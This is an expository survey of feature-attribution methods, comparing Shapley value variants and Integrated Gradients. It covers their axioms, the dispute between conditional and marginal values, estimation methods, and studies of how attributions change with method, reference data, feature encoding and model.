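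Conditional Shapley can also fail demand monotonicity. Let f = 100x + y, and suppose the data contains (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often. The attribution to y falls from about +16.1 at (1, 0) to about −7.9 at (1, 1), even though raising y from 0 to 1 adds a point to the output. In this data, y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, which adds 100 points, so learning that y is 0 raises the expected output considerably. A reader of these attributions could easily conclude that raising y lowers the output.

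Another of the preprint's objections, that conditional Shapley violates symmetry, is weaker. Let f = x + y, where the features are independent and each equals 1 or 2. If x is 2 in half of all cases and y is 2 in a tenth of them, conditional Shapley gives x 0.5 and y 0.9 at the input (2, 2). Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry because f treats the features alike and their values are equal. But each attribution is just the feature's value minus its average, which is 1.5 for x and 1.1 for y, and marginal Shapley returns the same numbers. Anyone who compares an applicant with a population should expect an unusual value to count for more.

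### From cost-sharing to attribution

Sundararajan and Najmi take their uniqueness results from economics. In a cost-sharing problem, several people each want some amount of a service, f gives the total cost of providing those amounts, and the method divides that cost among the people. The baseline is zero, nobody wants a negative amount, and a larger amount never lowers the cost. Under these conditions, Baseline Shapley is the Shapley-Shubik rule, and Integrated Gradients is the Aumann-Shapley rule. Eric Friedman and Hervé Moulin characterised both rules by axioms in 1999.

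A trained model need not meet these conditions, since its output can fall as a feature rises. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore convert an attribution problem into two cost-sharing problems:

1. Shift each feature so that its baseline becomes zero, and reverse its sign if its value in the explained input would be negative. By affine scale invariance, the attributions stay the same.
2. Write the shifted function as the difference between two functions that never fall. This is possible if the slopes of f have a limit, because adding a steep enough linear function removes every downward slope.
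3. Divide each of the two functions as a cost, and subtract the second set of shares from the first. By linearity, the result is the attribution for f.

For example, f = x1x2 − 2x2 falls as x2 rises if x1 is below 2. But f is the difference between x1x2 and 2x2, and neither of these falls as a feature rises when both features are positive. At (5, 1), Baseline Shapley divides the first into (2.5, 2.5) and the second into (0, 2). Subtracting the second from the first gives (2.5, 0.5), which adds up to f's output of 3.

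From this reduction, Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that Baseline Shapley is the only attribution method with linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance, demand monotonicity and symmetry, apart from technical conditions. They conclude the same about Integrated Gradients, with proportionality in place of demand monotonicity. Both results are false as stated in the February 2020 preprint, because the lists of axioms leave out completeness. A method that gives every feature zero, whatever the model and the input, satisfies every axiom on both lists. Doubling all the Baseline Shapley values also satisfies the first list, and doubling all the Integrated Gradients values satisfies the second. The omission is probably an oversight, since the preprint includes completeness (under the name "efficiency") in the cost-sharing theorem it uses to derive the Baseline Shapley result.

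### A gap in the proof

Adding completeness does not repair the whole argument. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the reduction is false as stated. Friedman and Moulin's theorems assume, as is standard in economics, that a person's share of a cost cannot be negative. Attribution methods have no such restriction, so the numbers they assign to the two non-decreasing functions need not be valid cost shares.

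Their counterexample uses a single feature and gives it the attribution f(x′) − f(x), which is the correct difference with the wrong sign. This rule satisfies linearity and affine scale invariance, the only properties the reduction requires. For f = x, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, it gives −1. The rule never gives a positive number for a nondecreasing function, so it cannot produce valid cost shares whose difference is −1.

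Completeness excludes this rule, but Lundstrom and colleagues have another counterexample that satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and affine scale invariance. They devised it to rebut a similar claim in a different paper. The counterexample is a path method. Path methods follow a route from the baseline to the explained input and credit each feature with the changes in output caused by changing that feature along the way. Integrated Gradients uses the straight route. The counterexample first goes around the edge of the square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then straight to (1, 1).

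For f = x1 × x2² at (1, 1), the straight part of the path gives (1/3, 2/3), as Integrated Gradients does. Along the edge, x2's share grows by 1 when x2 rises with x1 at 1, and x1's share shrinks by 1 when x1 falls with x2 at 1. The total is (−2/3, 5/3), so x1 gets a negative share even though the function never falls as x1 rises. This method also breaks symmetry, so it does not directly refute the two uniqueness results once they include completeness. But the proof needs the shares to be valid cost shares, and this example shows that completeness doesn't guarantee that.

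The reduction to cost-sharing holds once Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom they call non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative attribution if the output never falls as the features move from the baseline towards the explained input. For Baseline Shapley, demand monotonicity provides much of the same guarantee, because if a feature at its baseline value gets zero attribution, raising it cannot make its attribution negative when the function is non-decreasing.

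They also prove which methods remain possible without the more specialised axioms. For smooth functions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is an average over routes on which no feature moves backwards. Baseline Shapley is the average over routes that change one feature at a time. For the cube at (5, 1), these four axioms therefore allow x1 any share from 125 (if x1 changes first) to 215 (if x2 changes first).

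### Are the additional axioms convincing?

In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) prove a corrected version of the uniqueness result: Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. This holds for a broad class of neural networks and wherever the method is defined. Dummy and symmetry follow from these axioms, so they need not be assumed.

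This theorem relies mainly on the proportionality axiom, which comes from problems about money. If the return on a joint investment depends only on the total invested, each investor should receive a return in proportion to what she put in. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the axiom seems less natural for machine learning. It makes sense for a lender's model that adds an applicant's wages from two jobs, since a pound from either job has the same effect on the output. It is harder to justify for a model that adds income in tens of thousands of pounds to years employed.

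Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also compare how the methods divide a product such as x1¹⁰⁰ × x2, where each feature is measured from its baseline. The Shapley value gives each feature half. Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of the total to x1, because 100 of the 101 factors are x1. They find the equal division naive. But the product is zero if either feature is at its baseline, so an equal division is natural for someone who asks what each feature's presence adds.

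Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients agree on some functions, including every multilinear function, which is one where no feature is multiplied by itself, such as x1x2 + 3x1x3. They also agree when separate functions of single features are added to a multilinear function. Every feature in a joint term then has an exponent of 1, so dividing the term in proportion to the exponents is the same as dividing it equally. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves that only one method satisfies a short list of axioms for this class of functions. Outside the class, more than one method satisfies those axioms. The cube is outside it because of its terms 3x1²x2 and 3x1x2².

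No method satisfies every axiom, so one has to choose among them. Shapley-Shubik is the only cost-sharing rule that satisfies demand monotonicity, completeness, linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance and symmetry, but it fails proportionality on the cube. Sarpong and Commey consider it usually "ill-posed" to ask which of two attributions is correct, because this amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give four uniqueness theorems for Integrated Gradients, but they also think a single best method is unlikely to exist, and they recommend Integrated Gradients only where its axioms suit the task.

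### The baseline is still a choice

Even a correct uniqueness theorem for Baseline Shapley or Integrated Gradients singles out one attribution only for a given baseline. Suppose the lender compares A with C or D, who were both approved. Baseline Shapley gives A −4 for income and −3 for years employed if the baseline is C, but 0 and −5 if it is D. Both attributions satisfy all the listed axioms, which don't determine which of the two baselines to use.

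Sundararajan and Najmi see this freedom as useful. They suggest giving the baseline the same age as a refused applicant, because she can get a high-school diploma but cannot become younger. Age then gets zero attribution, and the explanation covers only what she can change. The same baseline would be a poor choice for an auditor, because age would get zero even if the model relied on it heavily. Where no baseline is clearly best, they suggest averaging over many, which is marginal Shapley. The user then has to choose a distribution instead of a single baseline.

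Another approach is to apply axioms to the value function v, which Shapley's theorem takes as given. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes such axioms and proves that only one value function, Joint Baseline, satisfies them. The axioms are meant to make v reflect both the model and the distribution of real data, and to prevent manipulation through the model's behaviour on inputs that hardly ever occur. They single out one v only for users who accept them, and those who think an explanation should depend on the model alone have little reason to.

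## Should absent features follow the known ones or be drawn independently?

Conditional and marginal Shapley values can differ when features are correlated. The difference is easiest to see when one feature copies another. Suppose x1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x2 always equals x1. The model is f = x1, so it ignores x2. At the explained input (1, 1), the output is 1, while the average output is 0.5.

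| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values of x1 and x2** | **(0.5, 0)** | **(0.25, 0.25)** |

The two versions disagree only when x2 alone is known. In that case, marginal Shapley draws x1 from the whole population, where half the values are 0. Conditional Shapley draws x1 given x2, so x1 must be 1 if x2 is 1.

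If we replace the model with f = x2, every real case gets the same prediction as before, but the marginal attribution reverses to (0, 0.5). The conditional attribution stays at (0.25, 0.25). The model f = 3x1 − 2x2 also makes the same predictions on all real cases, but its marginal attribution is (1.5, −1).

The three models differ only in their outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), two inputs that never occur. Marginal Shapley values depend on those outputs, while conditional Shapley values don't. Much of the dispute is about whether an attribution should depend on them.

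### Dropping a feature as an intervention

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the model f = x1 to argue for the marginal version. Sundararajan and Najmi had already objected that conditional Shapley can credit a feature the model ignores. Janzing and colleagues add a causal explanation of the problem, based on Judea Pearl's distinction between observing a value and setting it. A lender who observes that an applicant has spent 30 years in her job can infer that she is probably over 45, but typing 30 into that field of the form doesn't change anyone's age.

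The argument has four steps:

1. The model is a system in which the inputs cause the output.
2. A person's real features are distinct from the values that someone feeds into the model.
3. Setting some inputs by hand leaves the other inputs unaffected, so those keep their usual distribution.
4. The average output is then the marginal v, the average of f with the known inputs fixed and the rest drawn from the whole population.

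Drawing the absent features independently of the known ones requires no knowledge of how age, income and repayment affect one another in the world. The absent features stay correlated with each other, because the intervention removes only their dependence on the known ones.

If the argument is right, Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP was mistaken, and the simplification in their software was correct. Janzing and colleagues warn against trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional average more accurately.

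They also ran experiments on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor measurements. They defined the correct attribution as weight × (value − average), and the marginal values came closer to it. But this formula is exactly the marginal Shapley value for a linear model. By choosing this definition, they assumed the disputed answer, so only the causal argument supports marginal values.

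### Inputs that cannot occur

When only x2 is known, marginal Shapley must evaluate f at (0, 1), an input that never occurs. Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland object to this for risk-management applications. According to Sarpong and Commey's summary, they argue that evaluating a model on such inputs can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features. For f = 3x1 − 2x2, for example, the shares are 1.5 and −1, although the output is only 0.5 above average. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, report a similar objection by Christopher Frye and colleagues to "impossible data points".

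Real datasets contain many such relationships. In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) describes a model with two features, age and possession of a driving licence. Marginal sampling can combine an age below 16 with a licence. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues consider a dataset to which an analyst has added the feature x3 = x1 × x2. If x1 and x2 are fixed and x3 comes from another case, the three values almost never satisfy this equation.

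The model was not trained on these combinations, so its outputs for them are extrapolations. Two models can agree on all real cases and extrapolate differently, as the copied feature shows. A dishonest developer can exploit this. Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones KernelSHAP uses, so that the explanations look fair.

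A defender of marginal values can reply that f(0, 1) = 0 is a fact about the model, however rare the input. That fact may matter later, for instance if the lender starts receiving applications from a new group of people or a form contains an error. This reply is convincing for someone testing the software, but less so for an applicant whose explanation depends on how the model would treat people who don't exist.

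No method can fully satisfy both sides. A method that uses only the model's outputs on inputs that occur must return the same attribution for f = x1 and f = x2, because those outputs are identical. A method that is complete and gives zero to every feature the model ignores must instead return (0.5, 0) for f = x1 and (0, 0.5) for f = x2. Better estimation cannot remove this conflict, because the example involves no estimation.

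### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on the purpose. They call marginal values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data". This is a change for co-authors Lundberg and Lee, whose 2017 paper treated marginal values as an approximation.

One study illustrates the difference with health data on 25,535 people. A linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. Marginal Shapley assigned body mass index zero importance, while conditional Shapley gave it a share and reduced the relative importance of the other features, because body mass index is correlated with them.

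Such shares could help detect proxies, which are permitted features that stand in for a forbidden one. Suppose that in the copied-feature example, the lender may not use x1 but may use its copy, x2. If the model is f = x2, marginal Shapley gives x1 a share of zero, although the lender's decisions are the same as if the model used x1 directly. Conditional Shapley gives x1 a share of 0.25, but it would give the same share if the model were f = x1. An auditor may therefore need both values. Chen and colleagues point out that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find proxies.

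Researchers tested the choice on loans by training a logistic regression to predict default on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was expected because the log-odds are linear in the features, so a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the change from setting it to its average. The experiment confirms that marginal values predict the effect of changing one field on the form, but it does not show that an applicant can change one field without changing others.

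Their other experiment used gene measurements from patients with leukaemia. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes plus noise, and fitted a lasso model. Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, so the model may ignore a gene that affects the response. Conditional Shapley values spread credit across the group, and ranking genes by them recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal Shapley values.

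But Chen and colleagues got much the same result without conditional values by using another model. They fitted an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features, and ranked the genes by marginal Shapley value. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating what they needed for the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. This weakens the practical case for conditional values when researchers can choose their model, but an auditor who has to explain somebody else's finished model can't switch to another one.

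An explanation that is "true to the data" does not necessarily identify causes. In this experiment, spreading credit helped find genes that the lasso had dropped, but it also credits genes that merely vary with the 40.

### Adding a causal graph

If an applicant had stayed in education longer, her income would probably be higher too. Marginal Shapley ignores this effect because it changes only the education field. Conditional Shapley includes it, but also includes the reverse, as if raising her income could give her more years of education. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) proposes a version that includes only effects that run from cause to effect. Its v is the average output if someone set the known features in the real world and the other features changed accordingly.

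The user therefore has to supply a causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which. Data alone is not enough, because different graphs can produce the same data. For the copied feature and the model f = x2, the causal Shapley values depend on why x1 and x2 are always equal:

| Reason for the match | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 causes x2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x2 causes x1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Something else causes both | 0 | 0.5 |
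| Each affects the other | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Marginal Shapley gives (0, 0.5) in all four cases, and conditional Shapley gives (0.25, 0.25). Causal Shapley matches one or the other, depending on whether changing x1 would change x2.

Heskes and colleagues also separate direct from indirect effects. A direct effect comes from the feature's own value in the model, and an indirect effect comes from the changes it causes in other features. In the first row, x1's share is entirely indirect.

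Heskes and colleagues applied the method to a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13°C and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal Shapley values explained both predictions in nearly the same way, mainly by temperature. The causal version also attributed part of each prediction to the season, because 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. This is probably closer to how most people would explain the two days, but Heskes and colleagues did not test it on users and call for such studies.

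Asymmetric Shapley values, an older proposal by Frye and colleagues, keep the conditional v but average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If x1 causes x2 and the model is f = x2, x1 gets the full 0.5 and x2 gets nothing. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) applies this idea to genetic data. The method suits cases with a clear order in time, but its result can change abruptly. Suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two independent yes/no features is 1. When it returns 1, each feature gets 1/4. If the user declares that x1 comes before x2, x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 1/2, even if neither feature affects the other. Causal Shapley values with all orders weighted equally still give each feature 1/4.

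Few users know the full causal graph, so Heskes and colleagues let them give a partial order, such as season before weather, and say whether the features within each group share a hidden cause or affect one another. *cc-Shapley* (2026), a more recent causal method, identifies cases where ordinary data is enough, for example when the other features affect neither the outcome nor the feature of interest. In other cases, a wrong graph produces a wrong attribution, and users can't detect the mistake from the model's predictions.

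### What it costs to estimate conditional values

Marginal values are easy to compute, since software only has to copy values from the reference dataset. Conditional values need matching cases for every set of known features, and since exact matches are rare, an estimator has to fill the gaps. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, compare several ways of doing so:

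- Draw the unknown features from training cases that are similar on the known ones.
- Assume a distribution for all the features, such as a multivariate normal distribution, and calculate the rest from it.
- Train a generative model to produce realistic values for the unknown features.
- Train a regression model to predict the black box's output from the known features only.

Regression can estimate the conditional average because that average is the prediction with the smallest expected squared error. Olsen and colleagues recommend assuming a distribution if the user knows it almost exactly. Otherwise, they recommend generative models or a regression similar in form to the model being explained.

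The most accurate regressions tend to use a separate model for each set of features, which made large neural networks too slow. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) avoid training separate networks by using TabPFN, a neural network already trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes the training table as part of its input and predicts new rows without retraining, so one network can handle every set of features.

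Nobody knows the true conditional values for real data, so Olsen and Christensen measure the average squared difference between the model's output and the estimated v, over all feature sets and test cases. A lower score is better, but even a perfect estimate would not score zero, because the unknown features affect the output.

| Dataset | Features | Absent features drawn independently | Best earlier method | Best TabPFN version |
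|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 8 | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Wine | 11 | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| Adult | 14 | 0.041 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

TabPFN also had the best score on a version of the Abalone data with seven features. It did worse on Wine and Adult, where the models being explained consisted of decision trees and their outputs changed in steps. On Wine its error was about 80% higher than the best method's, although Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only marginally worse where it doesn't win. TabPFN was much faster, taking about 4 minutes instead of 12 hours on Abalone and three days instead of 35 on Adult. Part of this speedup comes from hardware, because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the earlier methods ran on ordinary processors.

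The exact conditional average has the lowest possible expected score by definition, so the scores for independent draws only measure how far the marginal v is from that average. Poor scores are therefore not evidence against marginal Shapley. The marginal v is furthest from the conditional average for Abalone, where the average correlation between the continuous features is 0.89.

Estimates of conditional importance can be least reliable when features are strongly correlated, which is also when the choice between the two approaches matters most. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) developed confidence intervals for conditional importance over a whole dataset. In simulations with two features whose correlation was 0.9, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 73% and 68% of the time. Larger samples did not solve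 the problem.

Conditional SHAP values don't necessarily vary more between runs than marginal ones. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), five runs on a diabetes dataset produced the same top three features in 83.9% of comparisons between runs for conditional values and 77.0% for marginal ones. The two estimators had different settings, so this doesn't isolate the effect of conditioning. Agreement between runs also doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

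Even with perfect estimates, conditional shares would depend on which features are listed, as with the lender's application number. Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues show that adding a copy of a feature also changes the shares. Suppose A and B are independent, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model is A × B. At (1, 1), each feature gets 0.375. If the dataset also contains an exact copy of B, A's share rises to 0.417, while B and its copy get 0.167 each, or 0.333 together. Two fairness audits of effectively the same model can therefore report different shares because one includes a redundant feature. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a "catch-22", since the version that avoids this problem relies on unrealistic inputs.

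### Attempts to settle the dispute

Rozenfeld, of the bank Capital One, argues for marginal values. He shows that, for two features, conditional Shapley values are the average of the asymmetric Shapley values under two opposite causal assumptions. When f = x2 and one feature copies the other, asymmetric Shapley gives (0.5, 0) if x1 causes x2 and (0, 0.5) if x2 causes x1. These average to the conditional answer, (0.25, 0.25). He concludes that the conditional approach treats correlation as causation and is "fundamentally flawed".

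The algebra is correct, but the conclusion follows only if conditional values are meant as causal effects. We can also read them as the average change in the expected prediction when we learn each feature's value. This reading requires no causal link, just as we can learn about the weather from a thermometer that doesn't affect it. Rozenfeld also leaves the problem of unrealistic inputs open, calling it a practical problem that can often be at least partly remedied. He presents no experiments to support his argument.

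Gnasso considers the choice unsettled and treats marginal and conditional importance as measures of different things. In one of his examples, the model is 2x1 + x3, which does not use x2, although x2 has a correlation of 0.8 with x1. Measured as contributions to the output's variance, the marginal importance is 4 for x1 and 0 for x2, while the conditional importance is 2.72 for x1 and 1.28 for x2. Both pairs add up to 4, so the combined importance of the two features is the same under either measure.

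Sarpong and Commey mention a compromise, manifold-aware Shapley values, which fix some features by intervention but fill in the rest only with realistic combinations. In the copied-feature example, x2 can realistically only be 1 when x1 is 1, so this method also gives (0.25, 0.25) and cannot distinguish f = x1 from f = x2.

Changing the list of features can work better than seeking a compromise formula. Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting the model in terms of independent underlying factors, for which marginal and conditional values are the same. They leave this to future work, and such factors may be harder to understand than income or age. Gnasso recommends reporting one importance value for a group of features whose correlations are around 0.9 or higher. If x1 and x2 count as one feature, the marginal and conditional values for the pair are both 0.5, whether the model is x1, x2 or 3x1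 − 2x2. This joint value is enough for an applicant who wants to know how much that information counted, but not for an auditor who must find out which of the two fields the model uses.

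## How much do attributions change when the choices change?

Two attributions for the same case can differ because the methods measure different quantities, because a method that samples at random gives different numbers on each run, or because the models are different functions. Taking more samples reduces only the random variation between runs. Many published measurements of disagreement mix these causes, so readers can rarely identify the cause from a single score.

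Bordt and colleagues (2022) showed how attributions change with the method, the model and the reference dataset. They drew the attributions as bar charts, scaled so that the absolute values added up to 1, and compared them by eye without calculating a disagreement score. For most comparisons, their supplement shows the first six cases in the test set, and the charts in the main paper come from these six, so they did not search thousands of cases for extreme ones. However, six cases are too few to show how often large differences occur.

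### Changing the method

Bordt and colleagues compared explanation methods on Adult Income, a dataset from the 1994 US census. They trained an ensemble of decision trees to predict from 12 features whether a person earned more than $50,000, and it was right for 87% of test cases. They then explained one person's prediction with exact SHAP for trees, interventional SHAP, LIME and DiCE, which searches for input changes that would reverse the decision. Exact SHAP gave age a large share, while DiCE gave the largest share to capital gains.

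Both results can be correct. Someone with no capital gains may be close to the average person on that feature, so SHAP gives it a small share, but a large capital gain might still be the easiest way to reverse the prediction. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that these methods measure different things. Their point is that whoever provides the explanation can choose among them.

Bordt and colleagues also compared SHAP with LIME on 2016 census data from California, using a model with eight features. The two methods gave very similar attributions for some people and completely different ones for others. Many cases fell in between, and the researchers leave it to the reader to decide whether those attributions count as similar.

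Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues measured the differences on a larger scale and called them the "disagreement problem". According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna's team compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median Spearman correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A Spearman correlation is 1 if two rankings have the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

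The preprint *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) compares SHAP and LIME on a credit-risk model trained on one public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. It ranks the model's 17 input columns by average importance, using 100 applications for SHAP and 50 for LIME. The two methods shared eight of their top ten columns but only one of their top three. LIME's most important column, whether the applicant owns a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. SHAP's most important column, the loan as a share of income, ranked third under LIME.

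The two top-ten lists shared eight columns, but two random top-ten lists drawn from 17 columns would share about six. The order of the eight shared columns agreed only loosely, with 20 of the 28 pairs in the same order and 8 reversed. Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite order, was therefore 0.43, a level of agreement that could easily happen by chance.

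Part of this difference may arise because SHAP and LIME measure different quantities, though Pratama and Tseng did not test this explanation. Suppose that owning a home changes the predicted probability of default by 20 percentage points, and that 10% of applicants own one. Relative to the average prediction, the feature contributes 18 points for owners and 2 points for everyone else, ignoring the sign, so its average SHAP importance is only 3.6 points. LIME's coefficient measures the effect of owning a home versus not owning one, so it is about 20 points for every applicant. A rare feature with a strong effect can therefore rank high under LIME and low under SHAP even without sampling noise.

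They also report that the sign of income's SHAP value is "close to a coin flip", since the more common sign appeared for only 53% of applicants. They treat this as instability, but a stable attribution can correctly change sign from one applicant to another. SHAP compares each applicant with the average, so even in a simple linear model, income counts in favour of applicants who earn more than average and against those who earn less. To detect instability, they would have to explain the same applicant more than once.

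### Changing the reference dataset

Bordt and colleagues constructed a small dataset with two population groups and used interventional SHAP to explain a model's output for one member of Group 1. They computed the explanation twice, first with only Group 1 as the reference dataset and then with both groups. The model and the person stayed the same, but almost all of the attribution moved from one feature to the other.

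The loan formula, 2 × income + 1 × years employed, shows how this can happen. Suppose an applicant from Group 1 earns £20,000 and has three years in her job, so her score is 7. Group 1 averages £20,000 in income and five years in the job. Group 2 is the same size and averages £40,000 and one year.

| Reference dataset | Average income | Average years employed | Average score | Contribution of income | Contribution of years employed |
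|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 0 | −2 |
| Both groups | 3 | 3 | 9 | −2 | 0 |

She scores 2 points below average either way, but the whole difference comes from her short time in the job when she is compared with her own group, and from her low income when she is compared with everyone.

This change occurs because the two reference datasets set up different comparisons, not because of noise. The choice matters most for groups such as women and men. If a lender compares women only with other women, a feature on which the two groups differ can get a share of zero, even if it is the reason women score lower than men. Bordt and colleagues note that the criteria for choosing an appropriate dataset in lending are unclear.

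### Changing how a feature is recorded

A lender can record age in years or in bands such as 30 to 39. Hyunseung Hwang and colleagues showed in 2025 that such routine choices can change SHAP values considerably, even when the model stays the same. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) tested whether the change is larger than the sampling noise and whether LIME's attributions change in the same way. Patel's study is a preprint and covers one dataset, one feature and one model.

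Patel trained a random forest on the Adult data and kept it fixed. Patel then replaced each age with the midpoint of its band before passing it to the model, using three, five or ten bands with either equal widths or equal numbers of people. In every setting, Patel explained the model's predictions for the same 120 people with KernelSHAP and LIME, turning off LIME's own division of features into ranges. Patel also ran each method several times on the original ages to measure the noise between runs.

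| Age bands | Median change in age's SHAP value, in percentage points | SHAP change ÷ SHAP noise | LIME change ÷ LIME noise | People whose predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 2.15 | 59 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 0.33 | 9.1 | 0.59 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 0.12 | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers | 0.62 | 17 | 1.15 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers | 0.36 | 9.9 | 0.99 | 3.3% |
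| 10, equal numbers | 0.09 | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.8% |

The change in SHAP values exceeded the noise in all six settings, but the change in LIME's coefficients exceeded it in only two. Without the repeated runs, all of LIME's changes could have looked like effects of the age bands, although most were no larger than the difference between two ordinary runs.

SHAP's changes were reliable but often tiny. With ten bands, age's SHAP value moved by about a tenth of a percentage point. Patel reports that 45% to 94% of people had a "large" change in SHAP value while their predicted class stayed the same, but "large" means larger than 95% of the differences between repeated runs. Because KernelSHAP's results varied so little between runs, a change could count as "large" and still have no practical importance. Changes were bigger with the three wide bands, where the median was about 5% of the total attribution.

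The result also doesn't show that KernelSHAP is oversensitive. With three age bands of equal width, the model treats everybody under 41 as if they were 29. Patel proves that KernelSHAP then gives exactly the attribution it would give for a 29-year-old under the unchanged model, using a reference dataset whose ages are also banded. A 40-year-old's age should contribute something different if the model receives 29 instead of 40.

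LIME has no such equivalence, because it samples its altered copies on the original age scale. Its surrogate can smooth over the steps between the bands. Its intercept can also absorb a change in the overall output, but SHAP values must change whenever the gap between the output and the average does. LIME's smaller change is therefore not clearly an advantage, and Patel does not recommend one method over the other.

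Banding hardly changed the rankings. The median Spearman correlation between the rankings before and after banding was at least 0.979 for both methods, and the median overlap between the top three features was 100% in every setting.

Two runs of KernelSHAP on the same person had a median rank correlation of 0.997, and two runs of LIME had 0.944. If the noise was similar in Krishna and colleagues' study, it cannot explain most of the drop to below 0.5 between methods. The more likely cause is that the methods measure different things, although the study's datasets and settings differed from those in the repeated runs.

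### What rank correlation and top-k overlap miss

Most measurements of disagreement use rank correlation or top-k overlap, the share of features that appear in both lists of the k most important. Four invented pairs of attributions show how these scores can mislead, if features are ranked by absolute value:

| One attribution | The other | Rank correlation | Top-2 overlap | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
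| (50, 3, 2, 1) | (4, 3, 2, 1) | 1 | 2 of 2 | The top feature's share falls from 89% to 40% |
| (4, 3, 2, 1) | (−4, 3, 2, 1) | 1 | 2 of 2 | The top feature counts against the applicant instead of for her |
| (4, 3, 2, 1) | (3, 4, 2, 1) | 0.8 | 2 of 2 | A different feature is the main reason |
| (2.02, 2.01, 2.00, 1.99) | (1.99, 2.00, 2.01, 2.02) | −1 | 0 of 2 | Almost none |

Rank correlation and top-k overlap both ignore the size of the contributions, so they can show total disagreement between attributions that are nearly equal. They also ignore the sign if features are ranked by absolute value, and top-k overlap ignores the order within the list. Rank correlation gives a swap between two irrelevant features the same weight as a swap at the top, so it can be low in datasets with many unimportant features even if the attributions agree on the most important ones. A useful comparison would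 also report the sizes and signs, and how much the attributions change when the same method is run twice.

### Changing the model

Two models can make the same decisions in different ways. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on the diabetes dataset that Sundararajan and Najmi had used, to predict whether a patient's disease would progress more than the median. The regression was right for 71% of test patients and the forest for 74%, and they agreed on 94% of predictions. Even when both models made the same prediction for a patient, their SHAP values could be quite different.

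Some of that difference may come from the software. Bordt and colleagues used an exact tree method for the forest and KernelSHAP for the regression, and the two methods can use different value functions. But even with the same version of SHAP, models that make the same decision can have different attributions. Suppose two models each have an average approval probability of 50%, and one gives an applicant a probability of 55% while the other gives her 95%. Both models approve her, but her SHAP values must add up to 5 percentage points for the first model and 45 for the second.

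The preprint *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP values of four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets. It included only cases in which all five models predicted the same class, about 68% of test cases on average. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models, the Spearman correlation between the two sets of SHAP values was below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

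Across 20 of the datasets in the preprint, at least one of the top three features differed in 76.8% of comparisons. This is a strict test of agreement, since a swap between the third and fourth features is enough to count as a disagreement. Only 8.0% of pairs had no top-three feature in common.

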